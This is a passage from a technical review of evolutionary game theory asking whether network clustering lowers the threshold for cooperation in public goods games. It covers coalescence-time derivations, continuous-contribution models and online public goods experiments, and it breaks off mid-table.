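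The advantage of having hubs depends on whom players can copy. In the standard model, two neighbours of a hub play in the hub's group but cannot copy each other unless they are linked. When Peña and Rochat let players copy anyone they played with, cooperation on scale-free networks fell so far that the advantage of having hubs largely disappeared. The hub's neighbours could now copy each other, and a defecting neighbour often earns more than a cooperating one.

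Inequality can also help cooperators on networks where everyone has the same degree. Perc (2011), in *Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?*, gave players unequal shares of each pool. On the square lattice, shares ranging from nothing to twice the average lowered the survival threshold from r = 3.74 to 2.45. A more extreme distribution, in which a few players received very large shares, produced less cooperation than this moderate one. The pattern was the same on the triangular lattice, which has a high C, and on a random regular graph, which has almost no triangles.

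### Clustering as a secondary predictor

In *Dynamics of multi-player games on complex networks using territorial interactions*, Schimit, Pattni and Broom (2019) tested several network properties at once. Each of their 20 players has a home site and, at every step, either stays there or visits a neighbouring site. Players who meet at a site play the game together, so group sizes keep changing and players are often alone. A cooperator gives up 1 and its co-players share a benefit of 2. Players with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and their offspring replace members of the same group.

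The researchers generated 755 types of network from five families, including small-world, scale-free and random regular networks, and varied how much players moved. For each case they estimated how often a new strategy, starting with a single player, would take over the population. A single cooperator almost never took over a population of defectors on any network. The results therefore show how well an established cooperative population resists a defector, not how cooperation starts.

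The average group size and the network's temperature, which in this model is the average probability that a player has company, were good predictors of how often defectors took over. Defectors took over less often when either was higher. The clustering coefficient on its own predicted very little, as did density, diameter and the average distance between players.

C helped explain variation that the main predictors did not, especially on networks with hubs, but the direction of its effect depended on what was held constant. Defectors did better at low C among networks with the same average group size, but at high C among networks with the same temperature. Schimit and colleagues attribute this reversal to the number of players who are alone. At a given temperature, networks with a higher C have smaller groups, and defectors have their largest relative advantage when players are alone, because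 a lone cooperator still pays the cost and gets nothing for it.

That assumption also affects the main result. When the researchers let lone cooperators keep their contribution, defectors took over more often, not less, as groups became larger.

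## What does mathematical theory say about when triangles matter?

Triangles lower the critical synergy factor when a contribution also benefits players two steps away and competing players are not direct neighbours. The public goods game under death-birth updating meets both conditions. In two-player games, and under pairwise comparison, the threshold does not depend on the clustering coefficient C. These results are exact, but they hold only under weak selection.

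### Tracing two strategies back to a common ancestor

Under weak selection, one strategy eventually takes over the whole population, largely by chance. If payoffs had no effect, a single cooperator among N players would take over with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if payoffs raise that probability above 1/N, and r* is the value of r above which they do.

The calculation is simplest on networks in which every position is equivalent, such as a lattice whose opposite edges are joined. Each player copied their strategy from a neighbour, who had copied it from one of their own neighbours, and so on. A strategy traced backwards in time therefore takes a random walk over the network. Two such walks eventually meet at the player from whom both strategies descend, and the average time until they meet is the coalescence time. Let t(n) be the coalescence time for two players who are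 n random steps apart, counting one unit of time whenever either walk moves.

If two walks n steps apart have not met, one move puts them n + 1 steps apart. So t(n) would equal 1 + t(n+1), except that an n-step walk sometimes ends where it started. This happens with probability p(n), and then the walks have already met and need no more time. Without this exception they would need T = 1 + t(1) on average, the time for two walks that start together to part and meet again. Hence

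t(n+1) = t(n) + T × p(n) − 1.

After very many steps a walk is equally likely to be anywhere, so p(n) is 1/N and a further step no longer changes t. This requires T = N. (On a lattice coloured like a chessboard, a walk alternates between the two colours, and the argument applies to the average of odd and even walks.) The result is

t(n+1) = t(n) + N × p(n) − 1,

which Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, derive in a more general form.

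Since t(0) = 0, the other values follow one at a time. A walk that has not moved is at its starting point, so p(0) = 1. It cannot return in one step, so p(1) = 0. It returns in two steps only if the second step reverses the first, so p(2) = 1/k.

A walk can return to its starting point in three steps only by going around a triangle. There are k³ possible three-step walks, and Ck(k − 1) of them go around a triangle, because each linked pair of neighbours can be visited in either order. So p(3) = C(k − 1)/k². The table shows the consequences for 10,000 players with eight neighbours each.

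| Steps apart | Coalescence time | Eight-neighbour lattice, C = 3/7 | No triangles, C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N − 1 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| 2 | N − 2 | 9,998 | 9,998 |
| 3 | N + N/k − 3 | 11,247 | 11,247 |
| 4 | N + N/k + N × p(3) − 4 | 11,715 | 11,246 |

Triangles make no difference until the players are four random steps apart.

### Comparing a cooperator with its rivals

Coalescence times determine how likely a player's neighbours are to share its strategy. When strategies mutate very rarely, two players differ only if a mutation has occurred since their common ancestor, and the chance of this is proportional to the time since then. The probability that a player n random steps from a cooperator also cooperates therefore falls in proportion to t(n). *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* (Wang and Szolnoki, 2023) uses the same relation to calculate thresholds for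 lattices.

Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competes for an empty site with the dead player's other neighbours, who are two random steps from the cooperator. Anyone n steps from such a rival is n + 2 steps from the cooperator. So the cooperator's co-players n steps away are more likely to cooperate than the rival's, by an amount proportional to t(n+2) − t(n). In a large population, t(n+2) − t(n) equals N[p(n) + p(n+1)].

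Under pairwise comparison, the rival is a direct neighbour, only one step away. The advantage is then t(n+1) − t(n), or N times p(n).

| Where a contribution comes from | Advantage under death-birth | Advantage under pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The player itself | 1 | 1 |
| One step away | 1/k | 0 |
| Two steps away | 1/k + p(3) | 1/k |

The clustering coefficient affects only one entry, the one for contributions from two steps away under death-birth updating. Whether triangles matter in a game depends on whether the game uses this entry.

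### Two-player games: the number of neighbours is enough

In the donation game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator pays c to give a neighbour b. All the benefits a player receives come from one step away. Under death-birth updating, cooperation is favoured if b × [t(3) − t(1)] is greater than c × t(2), or

b/c > t(2) / [t(3) − t(1)] = k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

The threshold does not depend on the clustering coefficient C. In a large population it equals the number of neighbours, k, so cooperators with eight neighbours need a benefit of more than eight times the cost, whether or not those neighbours form triangles. With only 100 players, they need 9.3 times the cost. *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives the same coalescence times and the same large-population limit.

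In 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues published the simple rule that b/c must exceed k. In *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (2007), Taylor, Day and Wild derived an exact condition for networks in which all positions are equivalent. They used inclusive fitness, which counts a behaviour's effects on relatives as well as on the individual.

Under pairwise comparison, selection opposes cooperation in the donation game however large the benefit, because a neighbour's contribution gives no advantage in a large population and a slight disadvantage in a small one. The same is true of birth-death updating. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, proved that on networks with equal degrees this holds for every starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors, so a solid block of cooperators does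 no better than scattered ones.

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) extends the death-birth condition to networks with unequal positions and links of different strengths. On these networks, selection can favour cooperation only if t(3) is greater than t(1). If every player has one partner with whom it interacts far more than with anyone else, the threshold for b/c approaches 1, so strong pairs can support almost any cooperative behaviour without triangles.

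### Group games: triangles lower the threshold

In the public goods game, a player's payoff also depends on players two steps away, because they contribute to its neighbours' groups. A player takes part in k + 1 groups, each of which splits its pool into k + 1 shares. If a player's payoff is averaged over its groups, each contribution that reaches it is worth r/(k + 1)². In terms of random steps, one such contribution comes from the player itself, 2k from one step away and k² from two steps away. (Some of the two-step walks lead back to the player, which accounts for its contributions to its neighbours' groups.)

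Multiplying these numbers by the death-birth advantages gives

1 + 2k × 1/k + k² × [1/k + p(3)] = k + 3 + C(k − 1).

The cooperator's advantage in benefits is r/(k + 1)² times this sum, and its average cost is 1. So in a large population

r* = (k + 1)² / [k + 3 + C(k − 1)].

Wang and Szolnoki report a threshold of r* = 81/14, or about 5.79, for the eight-neighbour lattice. Without triangles, the same formula gives 81/11, or about 7.36, so triangles lower the threshold by about a fifth when the number of neighbours and the group size stay the same. In Wang and Szolnoki's simulations with up to 10,000 players, cooperators ended up in the majority once r exceeded the predicted thresholds.

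The formula can be interpreted by counting shares. If a cooperator puts 1 into each of its k + 1 pools, the pools together divide its contributions into (k + 1)² equal shares. The cooperator gets back k + 1 of them, one from each group. A neighbour gets two, because linked players belong to each other's groups, plus one for every neighbour they have in common. Linked players have C(k − 1) common neighbours on average. The denominator is therefore the cooperator's own k + 1 shares plus the 2 + C(k − 1) shares of an average neighbour.

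| Network | k | C | Total shares | Cooperator's own | Average neighbour's | r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Square, four neighbours | 4 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 2 | 3.57 |
| Kagome | 4 | 1/3 | 25 | 5 | 3 | 3.13 |
| Triangular | 6 | 2/5 | 49 | 7 | 4 | 4.45 |
| Square, eight neighbours | 8 | 3/7 | 81 | 9 | 5 | 5.79 |
| Eight neighbours, no triangles | 8 | 0 | 81 | 9 | 2 | 7.36 |

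In a large population, the shares of a cooperator's contributions that go to players beyond its neighbours have no effect on the threshold. These shares help players who are somewhat more likely than average to cooperate, but those players compete with others who are equally likely to cooperate, and the two effects cancel. Triangles help because they direct more of a cooperator's contributions to its neighbours instead of to players farther away.

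The number of neighbours affects r* more than triangles do. Without triangles, r* rises from 3.57 to 7.36 when the number of neighbours doubles from four to eight. Part of this increase comes from the larger groups, but r*/G also rises, from 0.71 to 0.82. Adding the eight-neighbour lattice's triangles lowers r*/G to 0.64.

### Pairwise comparison: triangles drop out

Under pairwise comparison, the advantages in the earlier table are 1, 0 and 1/k. The sum becomes 1 + k² × 1/k = k + 1, so r* = (k + 1)²/(k + 1) = k + 1, whatever C is. This is the group size, so cooperation is favoured only when a contributor gets back more than it puts in. The network doesn't help cooperators because any benefit to a neighbour goes to the player's own competitor.

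Birth-death updating has the same threshold on these networks. Wang and Szolnoki connect these rules with death-birth updating by varying how much weight players give to their own fitness when they choose whose strategy to adopt. A weight of 0 gives the death-birth threshold. With a weight of 1, a player gives its own fitness the same weight as each neighbour's. The table gives r*, calculated from their formula, for eight neighbours in a large population.

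| Weight of own fitness | C = 3/7 | C = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.79 | 7.36 |
| 1 | 6.23 | 7.64 |
| 10 | 7.77 | 8.46 |
| Very large | 9 | 9 |

As players rely more on their own fitness, cooperation becomes harder and the benefit of triangles shrinks to zero. A population that updates by something between death-birth and pairwise comparison should therefore still show a clustering effect, but a weaker one than under death-birth updating.

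In small, dense populations, pairwise comparison can favour cooperation more than death-birth updating does. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* finds that in group games on networks with little clustering, cooperation can do better when players rely more on their own payoffs. The formulas for finite populations allow this if the network has no triangles and fewer than about k(k + 1)/2 players, where k is each player's number of neighbours. With 100 players and 15 neighbours each, r* is 19.5 under death-birth updating and 18.9 under pairwise comparison. But both values exceed the group size of 16, so contributing already raises a player's own payoff.

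### Public goods that spread from cell to cell

Some public goods travel farther than two steps. *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods* (Allen, Gore and Nowak, 2013) models microbes that produce a useful chemical, such as the simple sugars that yeast makes by breaking down table sugar. Each molecule moves at random between neighbouring cells until a cell uses it. The average number of steps a molecule takes, λ, measures how widely the good spreads. Reproduction follows the death-birth rule.

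They found that selection favours production if

b/c > 1/(φ₀ + φ₁),

where b is the total benefit of what a cell produces, φ₀ is the fraction that the producer uses itself and φ₁ is the fraction that an average neighbour uses. The public goods game follows the same rule, with shares of the pools in place of fractions of a chemical.

Triangles and longer loops raise both fractions because they lead wandering molecules back to the producer and its neighbours. Allen and colleagues' formulas let us compare the effect of triangles with that of longer loops. For yeast, they estimate that λ is about 3. The table gives the thresholds at that value for large populations. A branching tree is a network with no loops.

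| Network | Neighbours | Triangles | b/c needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | no | 1.82 |
| Square lattice | 4 | no | 2.66 |
| Branching tree | 4 | no | 2.77 |
| Triangular lattice | 6 | yes | 2.85 |
| Branching tree | 6 | no | 3.16 |
| Well-mixed population | everyone | yes | 4 |

With four neighbours, the loops of the square lattice lower the threshold by about 4 percent. With six neighbours, the triangles and longer loops of the triangular lattice lower it by about 10 percent. The line has no loops, but it has the lowest threshold of all because each cell has only two neighbours. In a well-mixed population, the threshold is the point where the producer's own share covers its cost.

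The effect of triangles also depends on how far the good spreads. If λ is small, the threshold is approximately 1 + λ(k − 1)/k, which depends on the number of neighbours and not on triangles, because molecules used within a step or so rarely travel around a triangle. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019) describes a more general model, in which the benefit at each step of the walk can take any value. The coalescence argument gives the same rule for that model. Under death-birth updating, triangles matter as soon as some of the benefit travels two steps.

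### Networks with unequal positions

On most real networks, some players have more neighbours than others, so the formula for r* no longer applies. Wang and Su calculate the coalescence time for every pair of players by solving a system of linear equations with one equation per pair, and then use these times to obtain r* for any network. A computer can do this in a reasonable time even for fairly large networks.

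Wang and Su started with a ring of 100 players, each linked to its two nearest neighbours on either side, and moved links to random places with increasing probability. As this destroyed triangles, r* rose. The effect was notable only under death-birth updating, as on networks with equal degrees. For the intact ring, where C is 1/2, the formula for finite populations gives an r* of 3.06, compared with 3.77 for a network of the same size and degree without triangles. Moving links also makes degrees slightly unequal, so the simulation alone doesn't isolate the effect of triangles, but it agrees with the exact formula.

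Triangles are not necessary for a low threshold, however. In a star network, one hub is linked to many players, called leaves, who have no other links. This network has no triangles, yet its r* is 4.

Under death-birth updating, the hub's strategy always takes over the site of a dead leaf, because the hub is its only neighbour. Payoffs therefore matter only when the hub dies and the leaves compete to replace it. Each leaf belongs to two groups: its own, made up of the leaf and the hub, and the hub's, which includes everyone. All leaves receive the same amount from the hub's pool and from the hub's contributions to their own pools. A cooperating leaf contributes 2 in total and gets r/2 back from its own pool, which no other leaf shares. It does better than a defecting leaf if r/2 > 2, or r > 4.

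In the donation game, by contrast, the star never supports cooperation, because all leaves receive the same benefit from the hub, and a cooperating leaf pays a cost that defecting leaves do not.

Wang and Su present the star as one of the best networks for cooperation. But in a large star, a leaf that contributes recovers its entire cost once r reaches about 4, since it gets half of its own pool and almost nothing from the hub's. The threshold for cooperation is low because most groups have only two members, not because the network makes costly contributions worthwhile.

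Two variations on the star are more informative. In the first, which Wang and Su call a ceiling fan, the leaves are linked in pairs, and each pair forms a triangle with the hub. In the second, a link joins the hubs of two stars, which creates no triangles. The table gives thresholds for graphs with many leaves, with payoffs averaged over groups. The last column shows the r at which a leaf would get back as much as it contributes.

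| Network | Triangles | r*, pairwise comparison | r*, death-birth | r at which a leaf breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | no | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Star with paired leaves | yes | 5.25 | 3.38 | 4.5 |
| Two stars joined at the hubs | no | 2.67 | 1.82 | 4 |

Pairing the leaves lowers the threshold under death-birth updating but raises it under pairwise comparison. Joining two hubs lowers it under both rules, and by much more, to a level at which leaves contribute at a loss. If players add up their payoffs instead of averaging them, r* for the joined stars falls to 1, the lowest possible value, under death-birth updating. Some networks without triangles can therefore sustain cooperation better than any of the lattices.

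### All the networks with up to eight players

Wang and Su also calculated r* for all 12,111 possible connected networks of three to eight players. In the public goods game, r* was 30 or less on about 99 percent of them under each of the three update rules. Only the fully connected networks, where all players share the same pools and a defector always earns more than a cooperator, could not support cooperation at any r.

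The donation game supported cooperation on far fewer networks, none under pairwise comparison or birth-death updating and about half under death-birth updating. Wang and Su attribute the difference to cooperators in the donation game getting back none of their own contribution.

These figures make the public goods game look more favourable to cooperation than it is. No group in these networks has more than eight members, so an r of 30 is far above the point at which contributing is in a player's own interest. On a ring of eight players, for example, groups have three members, so the dilemma disappears once r exceeds 3. Under pairwise comparison r* is 4.2, so the ring supports cooperation only when there is no longer a dilemma. Under death-birth updating r* is 2.45, so the ring can support cooperation while the dilemma remains.

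The best-performing networks differed between update rules, but all had few links per player. The worst were fully connected or nearly so. The survey did not compare networks with the same degrees but different numbers of triangles, so it provides little evidence about clustering itself.

Four real networks gave similar results. One records alliances among 16 tribes in the highlands of New Guinea, with an average of 7.25 links per tribe. Its threshold r* was between about 13 and 17, depending on the update rule and on whether payoffs were added or averaged, well above the average group size of 8.25. The other three, a school class, a food web and a group of barn swallows, also had thresholds above their average degrees. Wang and Su note that real networks tend to be highly clustered, yet all four had higher thresholds than networks with the same average degree in which every node has the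 same number of links, so any clustering they had did not make up for their other features.

### What weak selection leaves out

The threshold r* shows which strategy selection favours, but not by how much. Just above r*, a lone cooperator among 10,000 players has only slightly more than a one in 10,000 chance of taking over. A large difference between two thresholds does not imply a large difference in how many players cooperate at a given r.

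Weak selection also rules out the growth of cooperator clusters through higher payoffs. Patches of cooperators still form because neighbours copy each other, but they would form in almost the same way without the game. In the 1999 model, by contrast, blocks of investors expand because their members earn more than the players around them.

The strength of selection can change whether a lattice helps cooperators. On the four-neighbour square lattice under pairwise comparison, weak selection favours cooperators over defectors only when r exceeds 5, the same threshold as in a well-mixed population. In the simulations with stronger selection that Perc and colleagues review, cooperators survive from an r of 3.74. Survival is an easier standard than being favoured over defectors, but the lattice clearly helps cooperators in these simulations, an effect that doesn't appear in the weak-selection threshold.

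The death-birth formula gives the kagome lattice a lower threshold than the square lattice because of its triangles, but Flores and colleagues found much more cooperation on the square lattice at r = 4. They used pairwise comparison with little noise, so both the update rule and the strength of selection differ from those in the formula, and either could explain the discrepancy.

The theory does not cover imitate-the-best. Players using this rule respond to any difference in payoff, so dividing all payoffs by a million would change nothing, and selection cannot be made weak. The 1999 model and the 2004 test both used this rule, as did most of the simulations in which triangles strongly helped two-player cooperation. The theorem that C has no effect on the donation game therefore does not contradict these results.

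The formulas also assume that each contribution adds the same amount to the pool, so they need only the relationship between two players at a time. If the value of a contribution depends on how many others contribute, the calculation must include the strategies of several co-players at once. Peña and colleagues derived an approximate condition for such games that leaves out the effects of triangles. It agreed with their simulations on random regular graphs and on rings with two neighbours per player. In their simulations of the volunteer's dilemma, which also used weak selection and death-birth updating, networks with many triangles did worse than random regular graphs. The advantage of triangles in the public goods game therefore does not extend to every group game, even under death-birth updating, which favours it.

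Wang and Su report that their predictions can remain qualitatively correct when selection is somewhat stronger. But researchers know of no efficient method for calculating thresholds at arbitrary strengths of selection, so they still depend on simulations when selection is strong.

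## Does the answer change when contributions can take any value?

The answer changes in part. Killingback and Doebeli's group proposed their hypothesis for players who can invest any amount, but most later tests let players only cooperate or defect. When returns are proportional to contributions, the threshold r* from the all-or-nothing game also determines whether contributions rise or fall, so triangles matter in the same cases. When costs or benefits are curved, contributions can settle at an intermediate level, or the population can split into high and low investors. In these cases, triangles have a small effect on the level at which contributions settle, and their effect on splitting is unknown.

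### A slightly larger contribution

Suppose that everyone contributes x to each group except mutants, who contribute x + 0.01. Each player's payoff is then what everyone would earn if all contributed x, plus 0.01 times what that player would earn in an all-or-nothing game where the mutants cooperate and the others defect. In a group of five with two mutants and r = 3, for example, the extra contributions bring each member 0.012 and cost each mutant 0.01, compared with 1.2 and 1 in the all-or-nothing game.

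Shrinking all the payoff differences a hundredfold weakens selection but does not change which strategy it favours. If r is above r*, mutants that contribute slightly more have the advantage at every level of x, and contributions rise to the maximum. If r is below r*, contributions fall to zero.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*, derived this result for death-birth updating on networks where every player has k neighbours. Their threshold is (k + 1)²/(k + 3), which equals r* for a network without triangles. They simulated 10,000 players on the four-neighbour square lattice. Contributions fell to zero below the threshold of 3.57 and rose from a low level to the maximum above it.

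Weak selection is a milder assumption when contributions can take any value than in the all-or-nothing game, because a mutant who gives 1 percent more earns almost the same as everyone else. Selection on the mutation is therefore weak even if payoffs strongly affect reproduction. In Luo and colleagues' equation, the strength of selection changes how fast contributions evolve, but not in which direction.

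Like the formula for r*, the argument does not cover imitate-the-best. In *Adaptive dynamics with interaction structure*, Allen, Nowak and Dieckmann (2015) give a general equation for the direction in which a continuous strategy evolves, and say that it unifies earlier findings, including those of the 1999 and 2004 models. But the equation assumes that the chances of reproduction change smoothly with payoffs, and that mutations are rare enough for the population to be nearly uniform when a new one appears. The 1999 model meets neither condition, because it used imitate-the-best and about 49 of its 4,900 players mutated in every round.

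### How much the gains of co-players count

According to Allen and colleagues' equation, selection favours a slightly higher contribution if

(effect on the player's own payoff) + s × (total effect on its co-players' payoffs) > 0.

The weight s depends on the update rule and on who plays with whom, but not on the game's costs and benefits. In a large well-mixed population, s is 0, so only a player's own payoff counts. In two-player games under death-birth updating, s is 1/k on large networks where every player has k neighbors, whatever the clustering coefficient C.

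For the group game under death-birth updating, the formula for r* implies that

s = [2 + C(k − 1)] / [k(k + 1)].

With eight neighbours, s is 0.028 without triangles and 0.069 on the lattice, where C is 3/7. Triangles therefore more than double the weight selection gives to a player's effect on others. They lower r* by only about a fifth because the contributor's own share of the pool counts much more than the other members' shares.

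### Curved benefits and where contributions settle

A second fire engine usually helps a village less than the first. Luo and colleagues model these diminishing returns with a benefit that levels off as contributions grow. In their example, each member of a group receives 10 × (1 − e^(−total)), where "total" is the sum of the group's contributions, and loses 1 for each unit it contributes.

Contributions now rise only until an additional unit stops being worthwhile, with the gains of co-players weighted by s. With four neighbours and no triangles they settle at 0.53 per player, and in Luo and colleagues' simulations the population stayed close to the predicted level. The same calculation, with the weights above, gives the effect of triangles:

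| Setting | Groups of five | Groups of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Network without triangles | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Kagome or eight-neighbour lattice | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Best level for everyone | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Triangles raise contributions by about 5 percent in groups of five and 10 percent in groups of nine, but in both cases contributions remain far below the best level.

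The example is a mild dilemma, since players contribute even in a well-mixed population. When the pool is empty, a player who contributes an additional unit gets back almost ten times its cost, so players start to contribute out of self-interest. Luo and colleagues found that cooperation emerges more easily in the group game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is less surprising given that only the group game returns part of a contribution to the player who made it.

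Some goods, such as bridges, are worth little until contributions reach a threshold. Luo and colleagues model these with an S-shaped benefit. Suppose five players can contribute up to 1 each, and the benefit rises steeply (with a steepness of 5) around a total of 2.5 to a maximum worth 2 to each player. By their formulas, contributions that start above 0.40 settle at 0.60, and those that start below 0.40 fall to zero. The triangles of the kagome lattice would move these two levels only to 0.39 and 0.61, so in this game the starting level matters far more than the triangles.

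If the threshold is close to the largest possible total, contributions go to zero or to the maximum, depending on where they start.

### Following a rare mutant on a lattice

Hauert and Doebeli (2021), in *Spatial social dilemmas promote diversity*, extended this kind of analysis from well-mixed populations to spatial ones for two-player games. Their method, which Luo and colleagues later applied to groups, is called pair approximation. It works roughly as follows:

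1. Everyone invests x, and a few mutants invest y.
2. Offspring appear next to their parents, so mutants soon have other mutants as neighbours. While mutants are still rare in the population as a whole, the share of a mutant's neighbours who are also mutants settles at about 1/(k − 1), or one third with four neighbours.
3. Given this company, the researchers calculate how fast the mutants multiply. This rate is their invasion fitness.
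4. Repeating the calculation for many values of x and y shows which mutants can spread in which populations.

Pair approximation tracks pairs of neighbours and ignores triangles and longer loops, so it shows the effect of the number of neighbours but not that of the clustering coefficient. For the group game on the eight-neighbour lattice, it would give a threshold of 7.36 instead of the exact 5.79. The method is useful for studying how space affects investment but poorly suited to testing the network version of the hypothesis.

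### When investment rises from zero

In the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma under death-birth updating, investment rises from zero if the first small investment brings the partner more than k times what it costs the investor.

With the cost and benefit functions of the 1999 model, this ratio starts at 11.4, so investment can get started when players have up to 11 neighbours. With eight neighbours, investment settles at 0.36 under death-birth updating, compared with about 1.05 in the 1999 simulation, which used imitate-the-best. The update rule therefore changes investment about threefold, while C has no effect under death-birth updating.

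In the continuous snowdrift game, where investors also gain from their own investment, investment rises from zero in a well-mixed population if the first small investment benefits its investor more than it costs. On a network with k neighbours per individual and death-birth updating, the benefit only has to exceed k/(k + 1) of the cost, which is 0.8 with four neighbours and 0.89 with eight. Space helps here too, but only over a narrow range, because investment rises without it once the benefit exceeds the cost.

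### How a population splits into high and low investors

In 2004 Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback showed that gradual evolution in the continuous snowdrift game can split a uniform population into high and low investors. Biologists call this evolutionary branching. It cannot happen with linear costs and benefits. For quadratic ones, Hauert's EvoLudo tutorial *Origin of Cooperators and Defectors* distinguishes five outcomes, including branching.

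Suppose players can invest between 0 and 1, a combined investment of t brings each partner 6t − 1.4t², and investing x costs 4.56x − 1.6x². In a well-mixed population, investment evolves to 0.6, where each player earns 3.024 per partner. But a mutant who invests nothing would earn 3.096, and one who invests 1 would earn 3.056. Mutants on both sides of 0.6 do better than the residents, so the population splits into two groups whose investments move further apart.

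This happens because both curves flatten as investment rises, but the cost curve flattens faster. A player who already invests a lot can add more at a lower marginal cost, and a player who invests less avoids the first units, which have the highest marginal cost.

On a network with four neighbours and death-birth updating, the resting point rises to 0.77. According to Hauert and Doebeli, however, space suppresses branching, probably because mutants often play with each other. When two high investors meet, their joint investment is already large, so investing more brings little. When two low investors meet, neither has a generous partner whose investment they can exploit. By a rough calculation that ignores competition between neighbours, branching in this example stops when more than about 5 percent of a mutant's partners are also mutants. With four neighbours, about 33 percent are.

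Parvinen, Ohtsuki and Wakano describe the same tendency in populations that live on separate islands. If all islands are alike, branching is impossible when few individuals move between them. For a wide range of payoffs, branching is impossible at any rate of movement unless it also happens in a well-mixed population.

### Why space can still promote splitting

Hauert and Doebeli's simulations nevertheless produced more diversity in spatial populations than in well-mixed ones, especially when selection was strong. They attribute this to the lattice changing which mutants can invade. On a lattice, a mutant with a very different investment can sometimes spread even though mutants with slightly different investments cannot. Selection then cannot move the population to the favourable region in small steps, but a single large mutation or a lucky series of small ones in the same direction can.

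Pair approximation alone does not predict this, because it is normally used to follow very small mutations. But using it to calculate the invasion fitness of a large mutation does show the favourable regions.

Once two very different investment levels exist, a lattice can also maintain both, as it does with cooperators and defectors in the all-or-nothing group game. This requires strong selection, because under very weak selection one strategy eventually drifts to fixation. Strong selection probably also matters because it rewards a few very successful individuals. A non-investor surrounded by investors then has so many offspring that they make up for the failures of non-investors elsewhere.

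The splitting that Hauert and Doebeli found counts against reading the hypothesis as a claim that clustering makes everyone more generous. Space can raise the investment of some players while protecting others who invest little, so the average can rise without every player investing more.

Killingback, Doebeli and Hauert had also studied diversity in 2010, but in a different dilemma. In *Diversity of Cooperation in the Tragedy of the Commons*, players differ in how much of a shared resource they consume, and restrained consumers can coexist with excessive ones. The paper helps explain why generous and selfish individuals coexist, but it does not test whether clustering sustains the generous ones.

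### Investment without a network

Killingback also co-authored a rival to the network explanation. In *Evolution in group-structured populations can resolve the tragedy of the commons*, Killingback, Bieri and Flatt (2006) let players invest variable amounts in a public good shared within their group. Players with higher payoffs have more offspring, most of whom stay in their parent's group while some move to other groups. Groups therefore grow and shrink, and investment can rise from a low level and persist without a lattice or other network.

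Two effects favour investors, one of which depends on group size. If r = 3, a player in a group of ten gets back 0.30 for each unit it contributes, but a player in a group of two gets back 1.50. Whenever a group shrinks below three members, a player gets back more than one unit for each unit it contributes.

The other effect works even in large groups, because groups with more investors produce more offspring. Suppose again that r = 3, and that 20 players, half of whom contribute 1 and half nothing, live in two groups of ten:

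| | Payoff of an investor | Payoff of a non-investor |
|---|---|---|
| Group with eight investors | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Group with two investors | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average over both groups | 1.04 | 0.96 |

Non-investors earn 1 more than investors within each group, yet investors earn more on average because most of them are in the better group. This advantage does not last by itself, since non-investors become more common inside every large group. Movement lets investors found or rebuild small groups elsewhere. But if all offspring spread out at random, most groups would have a similar mix, and investors would no longer benefit from being grouped together.

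Investors in this model cluster in the sense that they have one another as partners, so the model supports the idea that high investors benefit from being together. It does not support the idea that triangles matter. If every two members of the same group were linked, C would be 1 however often offspring moved, but investment depends on how much they move.

### Continuous group games on networks

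Few simulations combine variable contributions, groups and a network, and those that do have not varied C separately. Luo and colleagues used the four-neighbour square lattice. *Compulsory persistent cooperation in continuous public goods games* (Li, Liu and Claussen, 2019) used the same lattice with pairwise comparison and let players contribute any amount from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues, however, changed the game so that members share only a fraction of the pool equally. The rest goes to players in proportion to their contributions, at an additional cost. In one run with r = 3.5, high contributors formed clusters and took over almost the whole lattice. But under the payoff formula at those settings, each additional unit contributed raised a player's own payoff by 0.42, so contributions would have risen without any clusters.

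Another of their settings gives better evidence that the lattice helps. When members shared 70 percent of the pool equally and the additional cost was 0.6 per unit, contributing became profitable for the individual only above an r of 3.64, yet cooperation began to emerge at 3.25. This shows that clusters of cooperators can help cooperation in a group game with variable contributions, but the lattice has no triangles, so the result cannot show whether triangles help.

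No published study appears to have repeated Ifti and colleagues' 2004 comparison using the standard group game. The theory suggests a simple way to do it. With linear returns, contributions go either to zero or to the maximum, so a small difference between two thresholds becomes a large difference in contributions.

One could run the game at r = 6.5 on the eight-neighbour lattice and on a random regular graph with eight links per player. Under death-birth updating with small mutations, contributions should rise to the maximum on the lattice and fall to zero on the random graph, because 6.5 lies between the thresholds for the two graphs. Under pairwise comparison, they should fall to zero on both, because the threshold is 9. For imitate-the-best, only simulations could determine the outcome.

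## Do people contribute more on clustered networks?

People do not reliably contribute more when their network has more triangles. The most direct test found no significant difference between highly clustered networks and one with almost no triangles. A later experiment found that fixed networks can sustain cooperation between people, even on a ring with no triangles, if the cost of cooperating is low enough given the number of neighbours. A third experiment, however, did find more cooperation on clustered networks.

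### Five networks with five neighbours each

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each game had 24 players with five neighbours each and lasted ten rounds. In every round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed point gave 0.4 points to the contributor and 0.4 to each of the five neighbours, so the synergy factor was 6 × 0.4, or 2.4.

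If everyone gave everything, each player earned 24 points a round, compared with 10 if nobody gave anything. A player who kept all 10 points while its neighbours gave everything earned 30, and one who gave everything while its neighbours gave nothing earned 4.

The networks ranged from four separate cliques of six players, each linked to all the others in their clique, to a random regular graph. The networks in between came from swapping links between the cliques.

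| Network | C | Average steps between players | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cliques | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two pairs of joined cliques | 0.80 | 1.81 | 3 |
| Ring of near-cliques | 0.60 | 2.54 | 8 |
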